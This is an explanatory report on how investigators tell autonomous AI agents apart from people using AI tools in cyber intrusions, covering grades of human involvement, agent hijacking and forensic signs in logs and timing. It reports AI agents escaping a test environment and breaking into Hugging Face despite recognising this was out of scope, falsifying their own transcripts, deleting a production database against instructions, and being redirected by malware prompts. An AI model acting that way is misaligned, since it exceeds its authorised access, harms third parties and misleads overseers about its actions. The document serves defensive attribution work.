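# How to tell an AI system acting on its own from people using AI tools

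## Who chose the goal, and who carried out the steps

In computer security, attribution is a reasoned finding about who or what was responsible for an act, such as a break-in to a company's network or the misuse of an online account. Until recently the candidates were all people or organisations, such as criminal groups, intelligence services and disgruntled staff. AI systems can now carry out most or all of an intrusion, and in 2026 some broke into systems that nobody had told them to access. Investigators may therefore have to decide whether an AI system acted on its own or a person was using it as a tool.

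The AI systems in question are agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop with tools. The model reads a task and picks a step, such as running a command or opening a web page. It then receives the result as text and uses it to pick the next step. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and standing instructions. The harness also determines whether the loop pauses for a person's approval, so two agents built on the same model can require very different amounts of human involvement. Scripted automation is older and simpler. It is conventional software that follows fixed rules and contains no language model. Intruders have relied on scripts for decades, so the absence of a person at the keyboard is not by itself evidence of AI.

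An intrusion usually runs through several stages. The intruder prepares tools, gains a first foothold (with a stolen password, say, or through a flaw in a public-facing program), looks around for accounts and machines, acquires higher privileges, moves to other machines in the network (called lateral movement), and then copies data out or does damage. Security teams describe these stages with MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' tactics and techniques. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) maps those accounts' activity to ATT&CK. The holders of 560 accounts, about two thirds, had used AI for preparation such as writing malware, while only 54 had used it for lateral movement. ATT&CK has no entry for an AI that strings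 the stages together and decides what comes next, so a team can describe an incident fully in ATT&CK's terms without recording who or what chose the steps.

Attribution was already hard before AI agents. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Rid and Buchanan described it as an exercise in minimising uncertainty, rather than a technical puzzle that forensic evidence either solves or fails to solve. They also noted how much can depend on "ascribing agency to an agent", by which they meant a person or a state. When an AI agent is involved, investigators have to ask separately who chose the goal and who carried out the steps.

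### Two questions inside "was it the AI?"

Someone who asks whether the AI did it may be asking about execution autonomy, meaning how far the AI, rather than a person, chose and carried out the individual steps. Or they may be asking about the origin of intent, meaning who or what chose the goal and the target. The answers can differ completely, as when a person chooses the goal and the target and the AI chooses and carries out every step.

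People chose the goal and software carried out the steps in a case that Google made public in November 2026, which its analysts believe to be the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system compares the code of widely used software before and after a vendor's patch, infers which flaw the patch closed, drafts an attack on that flaw and launches it. Google's researchers named the system exploit_agent and found no human in the loop at any stage, which is about as autonomous as execution can be. But people had set it up to break into other people's computers. Its code contained comments in Russian, and a configuration file included instructions on where to enter access keys for "auto-exploitation". On a staging server (a machine that an intruder uses to hold tools, stolen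 data or logs), investigators found victim data that pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto does not report whether a person drew up a list of French sites or the software settled on them while looking for unpatched programs, so it is unclear how specific the human goal was, though there is little doubt that people set one.

Even a strict definition of machine autonomy can include a human decision at the start. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI-driven attacks, reserves the term "autonomous cyber weapon" for a system that selects its own targets from a target set and chooses its own actions against them, with no real-time human approval of the individual engagement. The system does this "within a deployment authorisation set by a state", so under this definition a government has authorised the weapon's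 use.

Public writing often treats the two questions as one. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece by Richard Werner of the security vendor Trend Micro, concerns the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Werner observes that no operator typed commands during the attack. This describes how the steps were carried out, but the headline implies that no person was behind them. Yet Werner explains that the agent came from a company's internal test, run with safeguards deliberately loosened, and holds the company accountable for it.

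When an AI has carried out the steps, the more common mistake is to conclude that no person chose the goal. It is also a mistake to assume that the person who started the agent wanted what followed.

### Grades of human involvement

Most published scales of AI autonomy measure only execution. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) borrows its six levels from those used for self-driving cars, ranging from no tools to an AI that handles every security task without human intervention. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user's involvement. These scales are useful for comparing products. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), for example, graded 47 offensive and 35 defensive agent systems and found that 17.0% of the offensive ones kept some form of approval gate, against 85.7% of the defensive ones. Intrusions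 by ordinary attackers with current tools will therefore often involve no approvals, so the absence of approvals is weak evidence about whether a person was behind an intrusion.

A catalogue of real incidents shows how much an execution scale leaves out. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, coded 487 agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They graded autonomy by what the system did in the event, ignoring what its maker advertised, and they recorded separately how the event came about. In 336 of the records a generative AI system itself acted. Among those, the label "fully autonomous" covers 17 attacks or attempts observed in the wild and 16 safety failures in which no adversary supplied any trigger. The label is the same for both groups, and the origin of the harm could hardly be more different. (The counts reflect what people choose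 to disclose, as the registry's compilers stress, so nobody should read them as rates.)

A scale for investigators has to register where the goal came from as well. Five grades will do for most purposes.

| Human involvement | Who chooses the steps | Who chose the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | The AI proposes; a person accepts or refuses each step | A person |
| A person decides only at approval points | The AI, except at moments when its work waits for a decision | A person |
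| A person sets the task and the target | The AI | A person |
| A person sets a harmless task | The AI | The AI, which picks a harmful target or harmful means |
| No person currently sets any goal | The AI | No person |

Cases of the first grade are rare in the public record. Only 25 of the 336 registry records involve a system that waited for explicit confirmation, and two of those led to real harm. A looser arrangement is more common, in which a person asks a model for malware or advice and then acts on it personally. The registry has 36 records of this kind, 31 of them with real harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for AI in software security, accepts human approval as oversight only if the person sees the evidence and its uncertainty, and forms a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. Someone who clicks "yes" to two hundred commands in an hour has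 approved them in name only, and an investigator would do better to place that case a grade or two further down the table.

The standard example for approval points is GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. Anthropic says Claude needed human input at only "a few key moments". The case counts as confirmed because the company could see this in its own records.

The first report of an attack in the third grade came during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, said nobody had reported such a system conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world. It attributed this to models losing track of where they were in long operations and failing to recover from simple errors. Google's exploit_agent finding made that statement out of date nine months later. An earlier campaign came close.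 According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, an attacker, probably motivated by money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a framework there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. The framework harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours and did its own troubleshooting. But the attacker had made the initial break-in, and the scanning followed prepared playbooks, so the AI had less to decide than the word "autonomous" suggests.

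Two other reports from the autumn do not yet count as confirmed cases. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that Symantec's researchers found an agent built to run a complete attack without human intervention. The design is evidence of what somebody wanted the agent to do, but an investigator still has to establish what it did in a given network. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans*, describes an intrusion that was still under investigation, although the headline already attributes it to an autonomous agent.

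Harmless tasks that turn harmful are well documented. In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. It had a legitimate job to do and no attacker was involved. The registry holds 92 failures without an adversary, and 87 of them did real damage, though some involve physical machines, such as vehicles, without a language model. Cases in which an agent breaks into other systems while doing its task are newer. In July 2026 agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were working on hacking exercises inside a sealed test environment when they got out of it and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises. The task was more clearly harmless in an episode two months earlier, also described by OpenAI. An agent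 with a spreadsheet to complete could not reach the files it needed, and tried to break into an internal software store to get onto the internet.

Outsiders have found signs of something similar. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) traced OpenAI agents that had probed Australian government systems and other organisations' websites. They inferred from the searches that the original assignment was to look up public health statistics and other data. They relied on traces of the agents' activity, whereas the accounts of the two episodes inside OpenAI rest on the developer's own records.

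No confirmed intrusion belongs to the last grade as of early December 2026. *Defining AI Agents* notes that agents do not act unless somebody invokes them. Apparent exceptions have tended to turn out to have people behind them. Moltbook, a social network exclusively for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that about 17,000 people operated these accounts, with nearly ninety agents each. A real exception might be an agent that keeps running after its owner has died or forgotten it. Confirming one would be hard, because the investigator would have to show that nobody was instructing the agent, and failing to find such a person is much weaker evidence than that.

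### When an outsider redirects someone else's agent

All five grades rest on the assumption that the agent works for its human principal, the person or organisation that set it going and on whose instructions it acts. This assumption fails when a stranger's text or software gets the agent to do something its principal never asked for.

In one well-documented case, attackers used a stolen publishing token on 26 August 2025 to release malicious versions of Nx, a build tool that JavaScript programmers download millions of times a week. The versions stayed available for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025) of the security firm StepSecurity. Nx reports that a script ran as soon as a programmer installed the package, scanned the machine for sensitive data, and tried to use any AI tools it found. Snyk, another security firm, lists these tools as Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini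 and Amazon's q, all agents that programmers run from the command line. The malware started them with their guardrails relaxed and gave them a written prompt to search the file system. It then uploaded the data it collected to a public repository in the victim's own account on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The repositories' names began with "s1ngularity", which gave the attack its name.

Some of the tools refused the prompt and many carried it out, according to *s1ngularity*, a personal blog post by the programmer kfchou. The stolen credentials were then used in a second phase. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that at least 480 compromised accounts were used in this phase to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

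Kurmi called this the first documented case of malware using such AI tools for reconnaissance and theft. The claim holds if it refers only to tools already on the victim's machine. Malware that carried prompts for a language model was slightly older. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* also covers one example, LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported on 17 July. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* places the Nx method in a longer tradition known in security as living off the land, in which an intruder abuses trusted programs that the victim has already installed.

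An affected programmer's copy of Claude Code is hard to place in the table. It resembles the fourth grade because the programmer had given it harmless work and it went looking for secrets. But a person chose the harmful goal, as in the third grade, though this person had no authority over the agent and never saw the machine it ran on. The steps were also split between an ordinary script, which did the installing and uploading, and the model, which ran a search in between. The stolen data was published from the victim's own account, so an investigator who looked only at that account would trace it to the victim.

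An attacker can redirect an agent without malware. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything harmful in it. Kumar and colleagues list this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. With or without malware, the investigator has to ask whose words the agent was acting on when it took the harmful step, and the owner's instructions may not show this. Even specialists with time to read the sources find such judgements hard. The registry marks the causal role as debatable in 113 of its 487 records, nearly a quarter.

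### Intent can fade over a long run

An agent can also drift from its instructions without any outsider's influence. A language model gets its goal from text, and the original instruction sits at the top of a record that grows with every command, result and note. After some hours, the instruction may be a few lines in a document as long as a novel. Intermediate goals accumulate too. The agent may need a file to finish the task and a password to get the file, and by then most of the recent text is about passwords.

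Researchers call the result goal drift, which is an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instruction. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured it over records of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) by exposing agents to competing goals or first having them pursue another goal as a means to an end. All the agents tested tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and were under adversarial pressure. The drift was unintentional, unlike an agent deliberately hiding a plan.

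Newer models are better at keeping to an assigned goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent models kept to the goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they continued from a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too instead of correcting the drift. Drift may therefore spread between agents that read each other's output.

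It is uncertain how much of this carries over from a toy stock market to a network intrusion, and agents can also depart from their instructions knowingly rather than by drifting. About 700 agents joined the attack in the Hugging Face case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents joined despite recognising that the attack was out of scope for their tasks. Some were also working on assignments from another agent, so their immediate goal came from an AI, while the original goal came from OpenAI's staff.

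How much of an AI agent's intent comes from its instructions can vary, even within a single incident. The original instruction may explain nearly everything the agent did in the first hour but little of what it did on the third day. It therefore makes more sense for investigators to ask at each stage how closely the agent's goal followed from the instruction than to give one answer for the whole run.

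### Where the evidence comes from

The evidence lies in three places, usually held by different organisations. The victim's systems hold logs of commands, connections and file accesses. An investigator can learn a good deal about execution from these logs because they record what the intruder did, in what order and how fast, but they are poor evidence of intent. By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, its engineers had worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent framework had run the intrusion from start to finish. They did not know which model the framework used, and they could not say on whose behalf it had acted.

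Investigators have the best chance of connecting an agent to a person by examining the infrastructure the intruder used between the victim and the model, including staging servers, rented hosts, hijacked accounts and payment records. Somebody had to rent the server or write the configuration file, as with exploit_agent and its Russian comments. Sometimes investigators can also find the agent's task there. Majid and colleagues, who worked for 48 hours from public data alone, found a message on a public wiki in which an agent asked for particular Australian prescription figures. But some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, and the team could not rule out access to sensitive data.

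A model's developer, the company that trains it and often hosts it, may hold the agent's instructions, tool calls and written reasoning. These records are the most direct evidence of who chose the goal and who carried out the steps. Forrester, a consultancy, warns that investigators without a record of the prompt and the goal end up reconstructing intent from "infrastructure crumbs". In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July and connected the intrusion to its own test the next day.

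Developer records also have gaps. An intruder who runs a freely downloadable model on private hardware leaves no log with any developer. A customer's prompts show what somebody asked for, but the name on the account may be false or stolen. Agents can also interfere with the records. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the transcript, always on a small scale, by making it appear that they had run a different command from the real one.

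## Telling a person at the keyboard, a script and an AI agent apart

The victim's logs are usually the first evidence an incident responder gets. For years, responders began by using them to decide whether a person was typing commands live or prepared code was running by itself. A live intruder who loses one stolen account can switch to another and may start deleting logs, so responders try to cut off all of the intruder's access at once. By contrast, a script usually does the same thing to every victim, so responders can concentrate on the weakness it used to get in.

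### Signs of a person and signs of a script

Responders call live typing hands-on-keyboard activity, and they recognise it mostly by signs of human error and thought. People mistype commands and correct them, and they look up a program's help page before running the program correctly. They work in interactive sessions, which stay open between commands, and pause to read results. They improvise when something unexpected happens. Ballmer (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Attacks*, a blog post for the security company LimaCharlie, adds that even experienced operators leave a human rhythm in the logs.

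Scripted automation runs the same commands in the same order on every machine, with very regular timing. A script can react only to conditions that its author foresaw. When it meets anything else, it either stops or carries on as if nothing had happened. Ballmer notes that anyone who reads the logs afterwards can see the sudden stop. Many intruders run a script, read its output and then type commands themselves for a while, so responders do better to classify each stretch of activity separately than to classify the whole intrusion.

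The speed of an intrusion is weak evidence of who or what carried it out, because people with good preparation can be very fast. Defenders usually measure speed by breakout time, the interval from an intruder's first access to movement within the network, because intruders are easiest to contain while they hold only one machine. A related interval runs from first access to the theft of data. A speaker from an incident response team, quoted by Truth in IT, said this averaged nine or ten days a couple of years earlier and had since dropped to 72 minutes. The two intervals are not interchangeable, since a thief can take data from the first account he reaches without moving any further. In one such case the speaker described, the criminal group ShinyHunters fooled a help desk with an AI-generated voice, obtained an account with access to the victim's records in Salesforce, a customer database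 service, and was downloading thousands of them within 40 seconds. AI helped with the phone call, but the speaker gave no indication that an agent ran the theft.

### Why an AI agent fits neither description

The two-way sorting relied on adaptability and slowness going together, because only people could adapt to surprises. An AI agent adapts quickly, often answering an error message with a suitable new command within seconds. A responder may therefore mistake it for a person because it improvises, or for a script because of its pace. Ballmer warns that alarms set to either a human's speed or a script's speed will miss agents, which tend to fall in between. Counts of hands-on-keyboard intrusions that rely on improvisation and interactive sessions may also now include some agents.

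To illustrate the difference, suppose an intruder on a company's file server tries to bundle a folder of reports into one archive file, but the disk is full. In the invented log lines below, "tar" creates or lists an archive, "df" shows free disk space, and the computer ignores anything after a "#".

```
ALL THREE
02:14:05  tar -czf /tmp/r.tgz /srv/reports
          error: No space left on device

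PERSON
02:14:44  fd -h
          error: command not found
02:14:47  df -h
02:16:20  tar -czf /data/r.tgz /srv/reports

SCRIPT
02:14:06  sha256sum /tmp/r.tgz
02:14:07  rm /tmp/r.tgz
          (same commands, same error, on the next server)

AI AGENT
02:14:08  echo "=== CHECK FREE SPACE ==="; df -h
02:14:11  tar -czf /data/r.tgz /srv/reports   # /tmp is full; /data has 400 GB free
02:14:31  tar -tzf /data/r.tgz | wc -l        # Verify that the archive is readable
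02:14:33  echo "reports: archived, 212 files" >> /data/notes.md
02:14:36  tar -tzf /data/r.tgz | wc -l        # Verify that the archive is readable
```

The person swaps two letters while typing, corrects them, reads for a minute and a half and then finds another disk. The script goes on to compute a checksum for an incomplete archive, deletes the archive and repeats the failure elsewhere. The agent solves the problem in six seconds. It also writes a comment that no colleague will read, checks the result, records it in a file and runs the same check again.

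The response to a single error is not enough to tell the three apart. A script would also have switched disks if its author had foreseen a full disk, and a person might have pasted in a prepared command. Several different unexpected problems in a row, each followed within seconds by a suitable command, are much harder to explain without a language model.

### What Unit 42 found

The fullest published evidence on real agents comes from Unit 42, the research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns that Unit 42 tracked. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) puts their number at more than ten, all between July and September 2026, against targets in government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education. In each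 campaign, an attacker first planted a web shell, a small program on a web server that runs whatever commands the attacker sends it, and then handed over to an agent.

The handover allowed a direct comparison between the person, whose median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds, and the agent, whose median gap was 1.4 seconds. In one campaign the agent was active for 140 minutes across two days and ran about 800 different commands. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* describes this as one command every 1.4 seconds, but 800 commands in 140 minutes is an average of one every 10.5 seconds. Both figures can be right if the agent worked in bursts with pauses between them.

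Reactions to failure are more informative than pace, which alone would not distinguish an agent from a script. One agent tried five techniques in turn to gain higher privileges, and when ready-made programs did not work on the machine, it compiled its own there. Another, inside the systems of a US hospitality and gaming company, asked a cloud service for credentials in an older format. When the service refused, the agent switched to the newer format and got them. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports that in an earlier, larger case, an agent whose first attempts failed looked up publicly known flaws and moved on to more valuable ones. The attacker tried more than 460 targets through a mix of autonomous and manual work, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes.

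Some of the activity in the 2026 campaigns is weaker evidence of an AI agent. One agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server and placed web shells in more than 40 locations over 26 minutes, rotating five variants. A conventional script could also do this at that speed.

In every campaign, the agents' commands also contained section headers between rows of equals signs, as in the invented log, and comments that described the obvious. In more than half the campaigns, the scripts included notes explaining what the agent was doing and why. Such notes are useful to a language model, which works from the text in front of it, but an intruder who cared about secrecy would have little reason to leave them. If Unit 42 found some of its campaigns by looking for this kind of text, it was less likely to count agents that left none, so the figure for headers may be too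 high.

Unit 42 did not treat the agents as independent attackers. Faisal reports that a person set the objective, supplied the initial access and made strategic choices, such as telling the agent to target the payment system. The agent did the reconnaissance, stole credentials, moved between machines and reported back in machine-readable formats. At the hospitality company, the agent found the names of storage areas and immediately targeted payment and financial data. The logs could look the same whether a person had ordered the agent to find payment data or the agent had chosen it as the most valuable data it could find.

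In an intrusion that Unit 42 reported in September, the signs of AI were mostly in how the work was organised. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* mentions several agents running in parallel and structured files that carried information from one session to the next. The attacker also claimed during ransom negotiations to have used frontier AI models, but this claim is poor evidence by itself because an extortionist has a reason to sound formidable.

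### Mistakes that agents make

Typing errors used to point to a person, but agents make their own kinds of mistakes. Elastic, another security vendor, lists the signs that responders noticed in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart, which can happen when several agents work in parallel or one loses track of its earlier results. They followed technically strong moves with malformed or pointless commands. Responders also found large amounts of hallucinated input, meaning text that a model had made up. An agent that invents a password or file name in its notes may later try it, and the log will show attempts to use something that never existed. A person can also guess wrongly, but is less likely to act on a finding that nothing on the system suggested.

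Mistakes of the kinds Elastic lists suggest an agent, but their absence is only weak evidence against one. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Amazon recorded on a decoy server carrying out 94 actions without a syntax error. Elastic recommends using the signs it lists as context for other alerts and advises against blocking activity based on them alone.

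### How TrendAI graded three attacks

TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, had a different kind of evidence. Its researchers analysed three server environments that attackers had used against Japanese organisations and had left exposed. The servers held tools, scripts, target lists, results and command histories. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), whose title means "not only ARTEX", sorts the three into AI-driven, AI-assisted and limited AI assistance. (ARTEX is an autonomous system for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a network in order to find its weaknesses, and attackers had already turned it on companies in South Korea and Japan.)

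The AI-driven attack used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration testing tool. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the tool divided the work among 44 agents, from reconnaissance to theft and reporting. What TrendAI calls validation activity targeted at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, but the attackers did not necessarily get in. Each organisation was the subject of a report in the same format, with an index of evidence. TrendAI took this uniformity as a sign that the platform had produced the reports, because an operator's own notes would have varied.

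In the AI-assisted attack, a person was in charge and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-making. The campaign ran for 24 days in August and September 2026. In one intrusion, the attacker got in through a mapping server that still had its default password and stole land registry and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data.

The attacker with limited AI assistance ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 against network equipment from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha. TrendAI found traces of AI only in the development of the attacker's tools and scripts. The researchers judged the attacker experienced, with established habits for automating work and organizing evidence.

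TrendAI's grading therefore depends on which part of the work the AI did. An attack gets the lowest grade if a model only helped to write a tool, however much of the code it wrote. The principle is sound, but a victim would struggle to apply it. The identical reports, for example, were on the attacker's server, and a company with only its own logs might have seen the same scans and login attempts in all three cases.

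Finding an agent platform on a server is also weaker evidence than finding a record of what the platform did. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that most of the 1,000 servers hosted AI tools such as ARTEX. This suggests that such tools are now common among attackers, but it does not establish how much of any particular attack the AI carried out.

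Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro both sell products meant to stop these attacks, and their commercial interest sometimes shows in their claims. The Jerusalem Post quotes Unit 42's researchers as saying that AI-based security systems are the only effective defence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, compared the September report with its first version and found that Unit 42 had corrected it a day after publication to clarify that the attack was an intrusion and did not involve ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files. TrendAI's findings are more credible because they are modest. It called only one of its three cases AI-driven and stressed that the attackers still got in through old systems and poor settings.

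### What a person using an AI coding tool would also leave

Many of these signs show only that a language model wrote some text. A person who asks a chatbot for a script and runs it will leave the same headers and over-explained comments as an agent. A person who uses a coding agent and approves each command will leave almost the same traces as an autonomous agent, except that the commands will come more slowly. The table gives rough expectations based on how the tools work, not measured rates.

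| Sign in the logs | Person running scripts that a chatbot wrote | Person approving a coding agent's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and over-explained comments | Yes | Yes |
| Self-checks after each step | Yes, if the script contains them | Yes |
| Structured notes for a later session | Sometimes | Yes |
| A suitable new command or tool after each failure | Yes, after a pause to consult the chatbot | Yes, after a pause for approval |
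| Repeating a step that already worked | Rarely | Yes |
| Acting on an invented finding | Sometimes | Yes, if the person misses it |
| Several sessions at once, each reacting to its own results within seconds | No | No, unless the person approves without reading |

The last row is the best evidence of high execution autonomy that a victim's logs are likely to contain, because nobody can read and judge several streams of results at that speed. However, it does not show who chose the target.

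Programmers and administrators at the victim company may also use coding agents every day, and their commands will carry the same headers, comments and self-checks as an intruder's. Similarly, Elastic treats connections to language model services as normal traffic on developers' machines, not as an alarm by themselves. Before responders attribute agent-like activity to an intruder, they should check whether a member of staff was running an agent on that machine at the time.

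## What timing and activity rhythms show

Most computer systems record when events happen, even if they record little else, so nearly every victim has timestamps. An investigator can use these to work out an intrusion's tempo, meaning the rate and spacing of the intruder's actions. The table gives rough expectations for intruders who make no attempt at disguise.

| Measure | Person | Script | AI agent |
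|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per second | Well under one, unless the person starts an automatic tool | As many as the machine and network allow | Often less than one per session, with bursts of several |
| Gaps between commands | Seconds to minutes, longest when there is much to read | Regular, or set by how long each command runs | Mostly seconds, with occasional gaps of minutes |
| Parallel sessions | One or two, which the person attends to in turn | Many, all doing the same thing | Many, each doing something different |
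| Hours of activity | A working day or an evening, with breaks | Any, often from a scheduled start | Any |
| Pauses before important steps | Common | None | None, unless the step waits for approval |

An important step here is one that changes what the intruder can achieve, such as using a stolen password or copying files out of the network for the first time.

### Why an agent's gaps are short but irregular

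The gap between an agent's commands is the time its model takes to read and write, often with some hidden reasoning, plus the time each command takes to run. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) timed both in about 4,300 sessions of ordinary programming work with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The model took a median of 5.7 seconds, but more than 22 seconds one time in ten. Commands and other tools took a median of 0.3 seconds. Users took a median of 1.4 minutes to send their next message, and more than 20 minutes one time in ten.

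How much text the model has to write explains much of the spread. Codex typically took about 3.1 seconds to produce its first word, visible or hidden, and then wrote about 61 tokens per second, so writing *n* tokens took roughly 3.1 + *n*/61 seconds. A 40-token command would take under 4 seconds, a 940-token script about 18 seconds, and a 3,500-token script about a minute.

Models also need time to read their input. As Codex's input grew from about 12,000 to 185,000 tokens, the initial wait roughly doubled, from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds. An agent may therefore slow down slightly over a long intrusion in a way a script wouldn't, though ordinary network delays would often hide the change. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that calls to the same model varied up to 30-fold in duration within one programming run. The commands varied even more, with a package installation taking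 171 times as long as a quick text edit.

Some longer pauses occur when the accumulated text approaches the model's limit and the harness has the model write a summary to continue from. These pauses averaged 156 seconds across 3,170 summaries. An investigator could easily mistake one for a person stopping to read.

These figures come from programmers' agents. The agents that Unit 42 tracked were faster, with a median gap of 1.4 seconds between commands. At the typical speeds above, Codex could not write even a short command in that time. The attackers may have used a faster model. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) gave eight models a passage of several hundred words and a question about it, and the models' median answer times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Or the agent may have written several commands in one turn, which the victim's machine then ran one after another. If so, the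 gaps would cluster around a fraction of a second within batches and several seconds between batches. A median does not show this pattern, so investigators should look at the whole distribution.

### What speed rules out

Activity at a rate no person could sustain rules out manual work. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic relied partly on this argument, citing peaks of several operations per second in the GTG-1002 case. But network scanners and password-guessing programs have run at such rates for decades, so speed alone can't distinguish AI from scripts.

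A high rate of actions rules out a person only if the actions are separate decisions, each depending on an earlier result. A person who starts a scanner with one command may cause thousands of connections in the next minute.

A slow pace doesn't rule out an agent either. Xu and Li had twelve people, several rule-following bots and several AI agents do the same three shopping tasks on a test website. The median gap between web requests was 0.59 seconds for people, 0.40 seconds for bots and 3.2 seconds for agents. People and agents both took about 40 seconds per visit, so the people's requests must have come in bursts separated by long pauses, while the agents' requests were more evenly spaced.

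Xu and Li also trained four classifiers on 40 features of each visit, including timing. The classifiers' only mistakes were confusing bots and agents with each other. The test included only 24 visits by people, from four participants, which is too few to establish how often classifiers would confuse people with machines elsewhere. But the result fits the general expectation that bots and agents are harder to tell from each other than from people.

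Some AI systems may also act as quickly as scripts. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) compares a language model that takes about 2 seconds per decision with a small decision model that takes 33 milliseconds. If a system used the small model for routine choices and the language model for hard ones, most of the gaps between its actions could look like those of conventional software.

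Ballmer suggests that "fast but not metronomic" activity is a sign of an agent. This agrees with the measurements, but a script with random delays would also fit. Timing is therefore most useful when considered alongside how the intruder reacts to errors.

### Working hours in earlier attribution

Investigators have long used the hours when an intruder is active to estimate where the people responsible live. They convert timestamps to a single time zone, count activity by hour and weekday, and look for a time zone in which the pattern resembles a working week.

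In a well-known case, Mandiant (2013) traced the espionage group APT1 to four large networks in Shanghai after analysing intrusions against nearly 150 victims over seven years. Mandiant's report did not analyse when the group's 1,905 recorded remote logins took place. According to Security Affairs, the company released that analysis later, after it had become part of FireEye. *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that 97.5% of the logins fell on weekdays in China's time zone. Three quarters fell between 8am and noon or between 2pm and 6pm, with a visible lunch break, and another 15% between 7pm and 10pm. The pattern also matched timestamp data from the US Department of Justice. FireEye acknowledged that each piece of evidence could be explained away on its own, but argued that all of it supported the same conclusion.

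The hours therefore supported a conclusion that already had other grounds. They could not have established it alone, because China shares its time zone with Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. For another group, APT40, Google Cloud likewise combined operating hours with domain registrations, internet addresses in the Chinese province of Hainan and the language settings of the operators' computers. Hours can also help to describe separate strands of activity within one intrusion. In *Surfacing A Hydra*, Demboski (2024) plotted them for several clusters and found that one was active mostly from 8am to 5pm China time and peaked on Fridays.

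Automation made timing harder to interpret even before AI agents existed, but it did not remove all signs of human involvement. GoSecure (2024) found subtle signs of human behaviour in the timing of automated password guessing against decoy machines, presumably because people decide when to start and stop the software. A software setting can also produce apparent office hours. For example, the malware AsyncRAT can check whether the current hour and weekday fall within operating hours that its user has configured (MITRE ATT&CK, *System Time Discovery*, 2017).

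### What remains when an agent runs all night

An agent that doesn't need approval for each command can work through nights, weekends and holidays, so the timing of its commands reveals little about where its operators are. But the operators still have to sleep, and their routine may show in the timing of actions that need a person, such as approving the next stage, choosing a new target or restarting an agent that has stopped.

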